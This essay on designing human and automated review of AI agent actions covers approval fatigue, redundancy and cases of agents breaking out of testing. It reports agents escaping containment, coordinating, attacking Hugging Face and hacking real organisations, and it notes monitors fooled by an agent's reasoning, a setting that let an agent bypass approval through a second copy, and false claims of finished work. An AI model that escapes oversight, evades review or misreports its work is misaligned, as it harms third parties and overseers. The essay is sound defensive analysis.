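Microsoft's *Designing Secure Autonomous AI Agents with Defense in Depth* argues that the acting model must not decide when human review is required, because review exists to stop an agent from authorising its own consequential actions. A model's judgement is probabilistic, and an ambiguous or planted instruction can lead it to skip review in cases that review should catch. Microsoft wants developers to define the review triggers in code and have the software that runs the agent enforce them, even during a tool call.

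In Codex, the agent itself asks to leave the sandbox, but it can't avoid review by not asking, because the sandbox blocks actions that reach outside it.

Code can't decide alone how much review an action needs, because it can't tell whether "clean up old branches" covers the shared server. It is reasonable to let code set the minimum level of review and let models only raise it. The model reviewer could then ask an employee to check a harmless-looking reply, and the agent could ask for help whenever it is unsure, but neither could exempt a $10,000 payment from human approval.

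In Claude Code's auto mode, a command normally runs once the automated reviewer approves it, but according to Anthropic, a user can add an "ask" rule that prompts them about a given command even if the reviewer would approve it. The rule matches the command only as written, so, like other fixed rules, it can miss a differently written command that does the same thing.

### When nobody answers

AWS recommends a deadline for each approval request. When the deadline passes, the system should notify a second reviewer or a manager, or fall back on a safe default, usually refusing the action. Claude Code also refuses by default when its model reviewer doesn't give a verdict. If the review server returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action, and after ten such responses in a row it can end the agent's turn.

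OpenAI's Codex reports a timeout separately from a denial and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. The company's records should also keep the two separate. Otherwise, timeouts caused by a slow reviewing service will look like a rise in dangerous requests.

Refusing an action when no reviewer responds is safe only if doing nothing is safe. If the agent proposes suspending an account that a thief is emptying, an unanswered request gives the thief more time. For actions like this, the company should choose a reversible default in advance, such as freezing the account for an hour while someone investigates.

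Deadlines also depend on how busy the reviewers are. If cases arrive at random and take varying amounts of time, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average time from request to decision:

average time in hours = 1 ÷ (cases a reviewer can handle per hour − cases arriving per hour)

A reviewer who needs two minutes per case can handle 30 an hour. When 15 cases arrive each hour, the average case takes four minutes, including the wait. When 28 arrive, it takes half an hour, even though the reviewer can still keep up. A ten-minute deadline that works well on a quiet day would then cause many legitimate actions to be refused.

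### What the reviewer sees

AWS warns that review becomes a formality when the reviewer sees only the proposed action. It recommends also showing the agent's reasoning, the data behind it and the possible consequences, with the deciding facts highlighted so that the reviewer doesn't have to search through raw logs.

Showing the agent's reasoning carries a risk. Anthropic withholds the agent's prose from its model reviewer so that the agent can't talk it into approving, and a busy employee may also accept a plausible explanation too readily. It seems safer to put the facts first and the agent's account behind a link. For the customer file, the screen could show:

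- the customer's name and the kinds of data in the file
- the full outside address, with a note that the company has never written to it
- the passage in the e-mail that asks for the file, labelled as a stranger's words
- the rule that held the message
- the effect of refusing, which here is only that the stranger has to wait

Software should fill in these facts from the mail system and the customer database, since the agent may be mistaken about what it is sending.

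AWS also asks for a log of who decided, what they decided, and when the request and the answer were sent. The two times can show that a reviewer approved something without reading it, such as a twelve-page contract approved four seconds after it arrived.

### The hours each rule takes

Suppose the 10,000 actions in the earlier three-signal example are one day's work, every flagged action goes to a person, and each case takes two minutes to review.

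| Rule | Cases a day | Review time | Harmful actions among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any signal | 1,800 | 60 hours | 9.6 |
| At least two of three | 113 | 3.8 hours | 7.0 |
| All three | 4 | 9 minutes | 2.4 |

Sixty hours of review is a full day's work for seven or eight people. Compared with "two of three", the "any" rule sends reviewers 2.6 more harmful actions and takes 56 more hours, or almost 22 hours for each extra harmful action. The time per harmful action caught would be longer if reviewers failed to recognise some of them.

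A model reviewer can do most of this work. In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions, it reviewed 720 requests and left only 3 for the user. If each review took two minutes, a person would need 24 hours for the 720 requests and six minutes for the 3. Trębacz and colleagues describe this as roughly 200 times fewer stops for human approval.

Whether this saving is worthwhile depends on how often the model approves harmful actions. In OpenAI's synthetic tests, the model denied 90.3% of overreaching actions. It also denied 99.3% of actions prompted by planted instructions, counting only running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data. That rate falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, although OpenAI considers most of the additional misses too minor to matter.

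A user who sees only the three stopped cases cannot catch actions that the model wrongly approved. Sending the user a random sample of approvals would help little, because harmful actions are so rare that the sample would almost never contain one. An "ask" rule based on stakes is better because it sends the user the actions where a wrong approval would do the most harm.

### What 1,053 testers caught

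Anthropic's study of paid testers provides direct evidence of how people perform in this role. It is the source of the earlier catch rates of 13.6% for people and 89% for auto mode. A research vendor recruited professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. The prompt to approve the planted dangerous command appeared partway through each session, and the command never ran even if the tester approved it.

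Anthropic reports the two totals and the cases where the tester and the model disagreed. The other numbers follow by subtraction.

| | Model blocked | Model allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the model missed. If either could stop a command, the two together would have caught 943 of 1,053 (89.6%), compared with 89.0% for the model alone.

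If the testers' misses had been independent of the model's, the testers would have caught about 16 of those 116 commands. They caught only 6, so the commands the model missed were probably harder for people too. Shared difficulty also makes two model reviewers more likely to miss the same case.

The table also shows that the testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that the model blocked. If they had been given the final say over these blocks and made the same choices, only 137 would have remained. Nobody told the testers which commands the model blocked, and a warning would probably have made many of them look more carefully. Still, the result is a reason to let the agent try a safer route before asking a person to overrule a block.

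The results may not apply to every kind of human review. The testers had no projects of their own at risk and knew little about the environment beyond what they saw in the session. The study didn't test reviewers who can get information elsewhere, such as an employee who can phone the customer. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers and the model refused in this test, so the comparison covers only misses.

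Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result because it makes the product that came out ahead. The vendor recorded the testers' answers, but Anthropic commissioned the study and published the result in the post announcing that auto mode would become the default. The gap is too wide for a modest bias in the choice of commands to explain, but an independent repeat with people working on their own code could still find a much higher human catch rate.

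### Why more cases can mean fewer catches

Anthropic's study also offers some evidence of approval fatigue. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The model's block rate didn't change with session length.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these percentages compare different people and don't track anyone's decline over time. People who click through prompts quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, which would exaggerate the effect of fatigue.

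Even a smaller decline would change which rule is better. The "any" rule sends reviewers 9.6 harmful actions a day, and "two of three" sends 7.0. If the heavier load under the "any" rule reduces the reviewers' catch rate by more than 27%, that rule will catch fewer harmful actions in total. If reviewers caught 5% under "any" and 17% under "two of three", they would stop about one harmful action every two days under "any" and more than one a day under "two of three".

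Adding reviewers reduces the load on each, but it is expensive. To limit each reviewer to 50 cases a day, the company would need 36 people for the "any" rule and 3 for the "two of three" rule. The threshold of 50 comes from coding sessions, so it is only a rough guide to other work.

### Overridden alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have dealt with a similar problem for decades. When a doctor prescribes a drug, software may warn of an allergy, a high dose or a dangerous combination, and the doctor can override the warning. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of these decisions and found that average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%.

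Doctors may have good reasons for overriding many warnings. When pharmacists and doctors checked overrides against patients' charts and clinical guidelines, they judged 29.4% to 100% of them appropriate, depending on the study. Often the patient had already taken the drug without trouble, or the doctor planned to monitor the patient.

In a study by Nanji and colleagues, one of the 23, doctors overrode 77% of drug-allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about kidney function. Assessors judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney overrides, so the override rate alone is a poor measure of whether doctors were right to override. A company that sees a 97% approval rate for its agent likewise needs someone to check a sample of the approvals, separately for each kind of action.

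Inappropriate overrides do harm patients. Five of the 23 studies looked for adverse drug effects caused by them, and all five reported an increase.

False alarms can also affect how people respond to genuine ones. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that repeated false alarms can make overriding alerts a habit, so that clinicians overlook the ones that matter. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* adds that fatigue from one type of alert may make people less attentive to others. If so, many trivial prompts about file edits could make an employee less careful with a payment request. The company should remove prompts that people nearly always approve correctly, even if each one takes only a second.

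### Rare targets are easier to miss

Reviewers may miss harmful actions even when they aren't tired, because harmful actions are rare. Psychologists study this with visual searches, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray image of a bag. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

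*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It distinguished between how well people can tell targets from other items and how much evidence they require before reporting a target. When targets were rare, people required much more evidence, but their ability to tell the difference did not reliably change. This shift in required evidence did not differ reliably between professional searchers and novices. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, a possible sign of publication bias, so the average may be too high.

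Harmful actions make up about 6% of the cases reviewers see under the "two of three" rule, but only 0.5% under the "any" rule. The stricter rule may therefore improve reviewers' catch rate as well as save them time. The size of any improvement is unknown, because reading a command differs from searching an image.

Slowing reviewers down, for example by disabling the "approve" button for a few seconds, may not be enough to stop them missing rare harmful actions. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite earlier work in which people still missed rare targets after the experimenters made them wait before answering.

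Becker and colleagues had more success with planted targets. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among similar shapes, and 10% of the 250 ordinary trials contained one. Some students also received 50 extra trials, scattered among the ordinary ones, that always contained a T. After the student answered each extra trial, the screen showed where the T was. These students found more of the targets in the ordinary trials, and false alarms stayed rare. A later experiment suggested that the extra trials worked mainly by making targets seem more common.

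The benefit depended on the planted targets resembling the real ones. When students looked for both T and O, planting more of one letter mainly helped them find that letter. A company that tests reviewers only with dangerous deletions shouldn't expect them to get better at spotting data leaks.

Airports already use software that projects fictitious weapons into the X-ray images of real bags and tells screeners immediately when they find one. They use it mainly to train screeners and monitor individual performance. A company could likewise mix harmless test requests into its review queue, as long as approving one never carries out the action. At the ratio that Becker and colleagues used, a queue of 113 cases would need about 23 test requests, which would add 45 minutes of work a day. The company could also use the tests to estimate its own reviewers' catch rate.

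### How users escape the prompts

People who find approval tedious can turn it off. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users in June 2026 had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. Anthropic also reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules like the "python" one, but it doesn't make clear whether these two percentages are shares of all users or only of those with a rule.

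Sixty-two per cent of users had at some point used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode. If prompts catch 13.6% of dangerous commands when people see them, but a quarter of sessions have no prompts, the overall catch rate falls to about 10%, assuming a quarter of dangerous commands occur in those sessions.

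A permission that looks narrow can still be broad. Trębacz and colleagues found a Codex settings file that always allowed the command to start a second, unrestricted copy of Codex. The first agent could then pass the second any task it would otherwise have needed approval for.

Users may also bypass prompts more often as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites Anthropic data showing that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, while those with 750 sessions used it more than 40% of the time. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often when something looked unusual, which suggests they were still supervising it. An interruption can redirect a long task, but it may come too late to stop an irreversible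 command that runs in a fraction of a second.

From its work on an automatic code reviewer, OpenAI concluded that precision (the share of flags that are right) matters more for usability than recall (the share of problems the reviewer finds). It reasoned that defences often fail because they are too impractical to use. This makes sense for a tool that gives coding advice. But for an action that could destroy the only copy of a database, a company should accept more false alarms and prevent users from switching off the prompt.

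Some standing permissions are reasonable, because nobody needs to approve the same harmless test command every day. AWS recommends limiting each one to a specific command, resource or form of input, recording it, and making it easy to revoke. High-risk actions should either be ineligible for standing permission or require fresh confirmation at set intervals. AWS advises against wildcard permissions, such as the "python" rule, because they remove human oversight from a whole class of actions.

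### Reviewing the plan instead of each command

Claude Code can also present a plan before it changes any files. The user can approve the plan, edit it or ask the agent to keep planning. Users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that people look more closely at plans.

Users can probably review an agent's plan more easily than they can approve its actions one by one. A plan arrives before the work starts and describes it in terms the user knows, so the user can judge whether the agent has understood the task. A command in the middle of the work may mean little without the steps around it. Reading one plan also takes less time than answering dozens of prompts.

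A rejection rate doesn't measure how many dangers people detect. A user may reject a safe plan because it takes too long or uses an unfamiliar tool. Someone who rejected 39% of plans at random would reject about 39% of the dangerous ones without recognising any danger, while someone who rejects only 3% of commands could be catching every harmful one if fewer than 3% are harmful. To find out whether people catch more dangers when reviewing plans than when reviewing single commands, Anthropic would have to plant a dangerous step in some plans and count how many people notice it, as it did with single commands.

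A plan can also leave out the dangerous part. "Tidy the project's history and prepare it for merging" sounds harmless, and the user may not find out about the force-push until the agent reaches that step. The company could require each plan to list the files it will delete, the addresses it will write to and the money it will spend. The user would then approve specific actions, and fixed rules could pass those to the ordinary checks and send only unlisted ones to a person.

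### Small actions that add up

A reviewer who sees actions one at a time can miss their combined effect. If the support agent may issue refunds of up to $50 without approval, 60 refunds of $20 to the same person would cost the company $1,200 without reaching a human. The company can prevent this by keeping a running total of refunds to each customer and sending the next refund to an employee once the total passes a limit. It can keep similar totals for records opened, files deleted and messages sent to outside addresses.

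Auto mode also keeps a running count of denials, with a limit of 3 in a row or 20 in total. Codex has a similar limit and stops the agent's turn after 3 denials in a row or 10 within the last 50 reviews.

The two longer limits behave differently in long sessions. At auto mode's false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent that did nothing wrong would reach 20 denials after about 5,000 actions on average. Codex discards older reviews, so occasional false alarms don't build up in the same way, but a slow series of improper requests could also stay below its limit. Reaching either limit doesn't prove that the agent behaved badly. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean the reviewer lacks information about the user's systems.

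A count is useful only if something happens when it reaches the limit. In an interactive session, Claude Code asks the user, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. An unattended run may have nobody to ask. In March, Anthropic described Claude Code as ending such a run, but according to its current documentation, the agent continues without the blocked action. A company that leaves agents running overnight should therefore add its own rule to pause the run and notify someone.

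Instructions can also disappear during a long session. Auto mode's reviewer enforces a request such as "don't push" by rereading the conversation each time it checks an action. If Claude Code drops that message when it shortens the conversation to save space, the reviewer may stop enforcing the limit. Anthropic recommends a fixed deny rule for any limit that must hold.

Counting denials won't reveal a harmful sequence in which every step was approved. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods, taking steps that were each acceptable but could add up to an outcome nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused internal access to the model. Before restoring limited access, it added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions for signs that the agent is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety limit.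 The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm is false.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of tasks on which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. The evidence is limited, because OpenAI gives no catch rate and the model doesn't always repeat its earlier behaviour when a task is replayed. The first version of the safeguards was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since adjusted it to interrupt users less often.

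An alert about a whole session takes longer to review than a single command. If a reviewer needs 20 minutes to work out what an agent did overnight, that alert takes as long as ten ordinary two-minute cases. The alert should therefore show the few steps that caused it next to the instruction they appear to violate, with the full record available.

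## How added safeguards can create false confidence

The company now protects its customer files with a fixed rule, a model reviewer, an employee with a phone and a monitor that covers the whole session. If nothing else changed, adding another check that can only stop actions might help a little, and at worst would waste some time. It couldn't raise the joint miss rate, however much its misses overlapped with those of the other checks. But a new check needs its own software and access, and the people around it may start to behave differently.

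### How redundancy can backfire

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to post more guards at nuclear plants. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan warned that this could leave the plants less secure, for three reasons. An added part can cause a failure that defeats the other parts. People may leave the work to others. Operators who feel better protected may also take more risk.

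A guard, for example, may be working with thieves. Suppose thieves attack a plant once a year, each guard independently misses the attack 10% of the time, and each guard has a 0.5% chance of being an insider who steals material that year.

| Guards | Attack succeeds | An insider steals | Either happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.5% | 10.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
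| 4 | 0.01% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

Adding a fourth guard to a plant can make it less safe, because the guard gains access to the plant but has almost nothing left to catch. Checks on an AI agent create a similar risk when they need access to what they protect. A scanner that reads all incoming mail, or an audit log that holds copies of customer files, gives an attacker another target.

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a simple security system as guards were added. Common-mode failures, where one fault defeats several guards, made the system backfire, so that adding guards left it less secure. Shirking made the system less efficient and worsened the effect of common-mode failures, but extra risk-taking did not make it backfire. These results depend on the model's assumptions, so they are weak evidence of how often added guards make real systems less secure.

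Sagan drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems are bound to have serious accidents because their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw and the effects spread too fast for anyone to step in. A safety device adds parts and connections, which makes the system harder to understand. Six checks form 15 pairs that could interact, and ten form 45. The customer database, for instance, links the address rule to the phone call. Perrow's theory is hard to test because people can describe almost any accident afterwards as an unforeseen interaction.

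### Leaving the work to others

Psychologists call Sagan's second mechanism *diffusion of responsibility*. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), Darley and Latané had students listen over an intercom to a person who seemed to be having a seizure. Before the seizure ended, 85% of those who thought they were the only listener sought help, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening.

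Checking a machine's work is closer to what an agent's reviewer does. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked people to find defects on circuit boards. Some worked alone, and others received boards on which a robot had already marked the defects it found. The robot was reliable but missed five defects. People working with it found 3.3 of those five on average, while people working alone found 4.2. Both groups inspected almost the whole surface of each board and rated their effort as high, so reviewers may not notice that they are paying less attention.

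The robot still helped overall, because it had marked most of the other defects. If two reviewers are equally good and their misses are independent, only a large loss of attention cancels the gain from adding the second reviewer. For example, if one reviewer working alone catches 90% of harmful actions, two together do worse only if each catches less than 68%. When their misses overlap more, a smaller loss of attention is enough to cancel the gain.

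### A second human reviewer

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before one of them gives the dose. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama et al., 2020) reviewed the research and found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors or less harm than a single check. Of the three good-quality studies, one found fewer errors with double-checking, one found no association, and one reported only how often nurses did the checks.

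In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), Westbrook and colleagues watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses, but only 36 of these (1%) got an independent one. For more than 92%, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. Double-checking had no clear association with errors on these doses.

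When the second check was optional, nurses did one for about a quarter of doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. People may check more carefully when they have chosen to, or more careful nurses may be more likely to ask for a second check. An observational study can't separate these explanations, and this one included too few independent checks to show much about how well independent checks work.

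An earlier experiment was more encouraging. Douglass and colleagues (2018), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors*, planted two errors in a simulated emergency. Among nurses checking alone, 91% missed a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight, compared with 67% of those working with a second checker. The single checkers missed a wrong vial 46% of the time, while every pair caught it. Most pairs still missed the wrong dose. The study had only 43 pairs of nurses, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

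A second person may help less when both people rely on the same automated aid. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow such an aid instead of looking for other information. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka et al., 2000) compared two-person crews with individuals in a flight simulation. Crews were as likely as individuals to miss a problem that the aid had failed to report, and to follow the aid when other instruments contradicted it. Training about automation bias reduced the second kind of error but not the first.

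If a company wants two employees to approve releasing a customer's file, the second should not see the first one's decision or rely only on the same information on screen. One could phone the customer while the other asks the account manager whether the customer has a new accountant.

European law requires a second reviewer in one narrow case. Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition that picks a person out of a crowd. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law has postponed it to 2 December 2027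 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

The article doesn't cover an agent that sends e-mail, but a company might copy its two-person rule. If so, the important part is that the two people verify "separately". The Act's recitals suggest that it could be enough for the system to log the two verifications automatically. Nearly all the nurses in Westbrook's study could have produced such a log, but it would show only that two people pressed a button, not whether the second had looked at anything except the first one's answer.

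### Taking more risk, and the engineers' reply

The evidence for Sagan's third mechanism is mixed, and people don't always respond to added safety by taking more risk. Economists have long debated whether drivers who wear seat belts drive less carefully. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, found that higher belt use reduced deaths, with no significant sign of less careful driving.

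A company running agents can openly remove one control because another exists. This is often sensible. Codex, for example, drops most approval prompts because it has a sandbox. But the remaining control then has to cover more risks, so someone should test it again before the company relies on it.

Nuclear and process engineers can partly answer Sagan. He shows that extra guards can backfire, but not that they usually do, and the independence tests in layer of protection analysis rule out some of the cases he worried about. US regulators also test nuclear plants' guards with mock attacks. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Security*, each plant faced a mock attack about every eight years before the 2001 terrorist attacks and about every three years afterwards.

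People still want reassurance even when they have rules and exercises. A Belfer Center article on why security fails says that people in nuclear security naturally tend to seek "assurance" that the protection is adequate. It recommends looking for the combination of measures that lowers the risk most. For an added check, this means asking how much the risk would change if the check were removed.

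### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off its product safeguards so that the tests would measure the models' full ability, and it relied on containment. Each agent ran in its own closed environment, with no direct internet access and no intended contact with other agents. Security tools monitored for suspicious activity. Agents got software from an internal package store, which OpenAI had set up partly to reduce contact with the outside.

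That store was the common cause because it connected environments that were supposed to be separate, and once agents had exploited flaws in it, they could also use it to reach the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

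This fits Sagan's first mechanism, because a part meant to reduce exposure carried the failure from one environment to the next. It also fits Perrow's account of ordinary parts combining badly. One of those parts was a set of tasks that may have been impossible. These tasks made up 22% of the test, and no model had ever solved them. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from this set.

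Monitoring produced warnings. In late May an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alert led responders to the cyber test, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after the store had crashed, responders found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the store, closed the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day agents got out through a different flaw. On 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack.

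OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in stronger sandboxes behind two separate layers of network isolation. It has also extended monitoring of the models' written reasoning to training and testing. The most serious alerts page staff day and night, and if staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule would probably have stopped the test behind the June alert, because responders had already confirmed that something was wrong.

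OpenAI reports that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach, and that Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tried. OpenAI ran these tests itself, on an incident it had already studied. Even a correct flag prevents harm only if it blocks the action or somebody responds to it. METR did not assess the planned fixes, and it warns that it had to leave much of its analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

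### Anthropic's open test environments

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests in environments built by a contractor, Irregular. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open. Neither company knew this, which Anthropic attributes to a misunderstanding between them.

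The arrangement seemed to have several safeguards: a closed environment, an experienced contractor, a trained model and records for later review. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. Nobody had verified that configuration before the tests started or was watching the tests in real time.

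The false statement about the internet also weakened the models' own restraint, because they could treat real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic at first gave this as the main explanation. It later judged the models more harshly, finding that they tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real. When researchers replayed the most serious case with clearer evidence, the model, Mythos 5, stopped only once the evidence was unambiguous.

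That misreading could also have caused another check to fail. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's talk of a simulation misled them. A monitor that relies on the agent's explanation can fail for the same reason the agent does. Auto mode's reviewer, which doesn't see the agent's prose, would have blocked two of the three incidents.

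In its first search, Anthropic missed a fourth incident, from January, which it found in August. In a letter, the office of US Representative Casar argues that nothing in Anthropic's response suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The criticism seems fair for the systems of that time. Anthropic began looking only after another company's failure, and the two affected organisations it had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything either.

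Anthropic has since added a classifier that blocks attempts to leave a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asks outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation, confirm that each task can be solved, and phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". That instruction still applies if the connection turns out to be open, but the statement "You do not have internet access" would be false.

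### One contractor, several companies

If several AI developers hire the same outside tester, one weakness at the tester can affect them all, even though the tester can look like an independent check on each developer.

In August 2026 Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company during a test. CTV News reports that Meta blamed Irregular, which ran the test, for a misconfiguration that gave the model unintended internet access. According to a report quoted by Willison (2026), Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, also during a test run by Irregular. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) lists OpenAI among the companies whose models breached outside organisations while Irregular was testing them, although the Hugging Face attack began in OpenAI's own research environment.

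Each developer had assumed the contractor's environment was closed. The contractor was the common cause, but a developer reviewing only its own systems would not have seen that others depended on it in the same way. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* acknowledges that internet access was unintentionally available. The company told Semafor there were no open issues.

Less public information is available about Meta's changes than about OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Meta said in August that it would publish more once it had established the facts (Ticong, 2026, *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test*). Anthropic's new conditions apply to every partner that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. A company that buys checks from a supplier could set a similar condition and ask for a dated test result, since a contract or a good reputation doesn't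 show that a connection is closed.

### Signs to look for

Signs of false confidence can appear in ordinary records before any incident. Each sign also has an innocent explanation, so the company needs a way to tell whether it reflects false confidence.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| A check never fires | Earlier checks stop everything | Send it a harmless test case that it should flag |
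| A reviewer never refuses | Every request was sound | Plant test requests and look at the time spent on each case |
| The second reviewer always agrees with the first | Both are right | Hide the first verdict in a sample of cases |
| Staff close alerts without changing anything | The alerts were false | Have someone else re-examine a sample |
| Two teams each believe that the other tested a setting | One of them did | Ask for the result and its date |
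| A permission grows because "another check will catch it" | The other check does cover the action | Name that check and test it on that action |

An absence of flags is more informative when the company knows the check's false-alarm rate. A working check with a 0.4% rate should flag about four of every 1,000 harmless actions, and has only about a 2% chance of flagging none. If it flags none of 10,000 actions, it is almost certainly switched off, disconnected or monitoring the wrong traffic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats for eleven months. Counting flags for each group of users might have exposed the gap much sooner.

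Dismissed flags should be checked again because reviewers can be wrong. When Anthropic reviewed its model training environments, it found that human reviewers had dismissed some valid flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in use. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

Growing permissions are the hardest sign to spot, because each step can look reasonable. Suppose the IT team lets the support agent open every customer's file because it expects the model reviewer to catch any misuse. A few months later, the team relaxes the reviewer because a rule holds mail to new addresses. Then it adds exceptions to that rule because an employee phones the customer in doubtful cases. But the rule now holds fewer messages, so fewer cases reach the employee. To prevent this, the company can record which check each permission relies on, and require the permission's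 owner to review the permission again before anyone weakens that check.

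## Testing whether the whole set of checks reduces harm

With a record of which permission relies on which check, the company knows what to look at before it weakens anything. But neither that record nor a count of blocked actions shows how much harm each check prevents. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a denial by Claude Code's auto mode, and offers this as evidence that the reviewer is useful. But false alarms alone could produce that figure, because at auto mode's published false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one denial. To find out what a check prevents, the company has to run the same actions with and without it and compare the results.

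### Defining the harms

The test starts with a list of outcomes to avoid, each worded so that someone can inspect the company's systems afterwards and tell whether it happened. For example, "a customer's file reaches an address that the customer never approved" is specific enough to check by looking at the mail server and asking the customer, while "the agent leaks data" is too vague.

*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows how to test whether checks reduce harm, using six coding agents. The researchers planted misleading material around 23 ordinary programming tasks. After each run, software outside the agent's reach inspected the files, databases and network traffic, checking separately for signs of harm and for the work the user had requested. They didn't rely on what the agent wrote, because an agent can refuse in words and still make the forbidden tool call.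 An agent's claims of success can also be wrong. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), Codex reported a task complete in 11 of 36 steps while failing most of the hidden tests.

Measuring how much work the agent completes is as important as measuring harm. When Zhu and colleagues marked a project as untrusted, one product, Gemini CLI, did not start in any of the 40 trials. No attack succeeded, but no task was completed either, so a test that counted only successful attacks would have given that setting a perfect score.

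The company also has to decide when a catch counts. Apollo Research, an AI safety company that tested Anthropic's reviewer, asks in *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) whether a check should step in when an agent introduces a risky change or only when the agent executes or publishes it. A workable deadline is the last moment when stopping the agent still prevents the harm, with any later objection counted as a miss. The check would then have to object before a customer's file is sent, or before a script that deletes records is first run.

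### Building the labelled set

Harmful examples can come from past incidents, near misses and actions that staff had to reverse. There will be few of these, so the company will have to invent the rest. It should report results for real and invented cases separately, because the choice of cases can affect the miss rate more than any change to the checks.

In Anthropic's own tests, auto mode missed 5.7% of data leaks invented for the test and 17% of real overreaching actions. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) then tested it independently on 128 prompts in which the user's aim was clear but the target, the extent or the risk was not. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the harmful actions (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%). More than a third of the 253 actions examined never reached its reviewer, because auto mode lets edits inside the project proceed without review. Even among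 the 160 that did, the reviewer missed 70.3% of the harmful actions and flagged 31.9% of the harmless ones.

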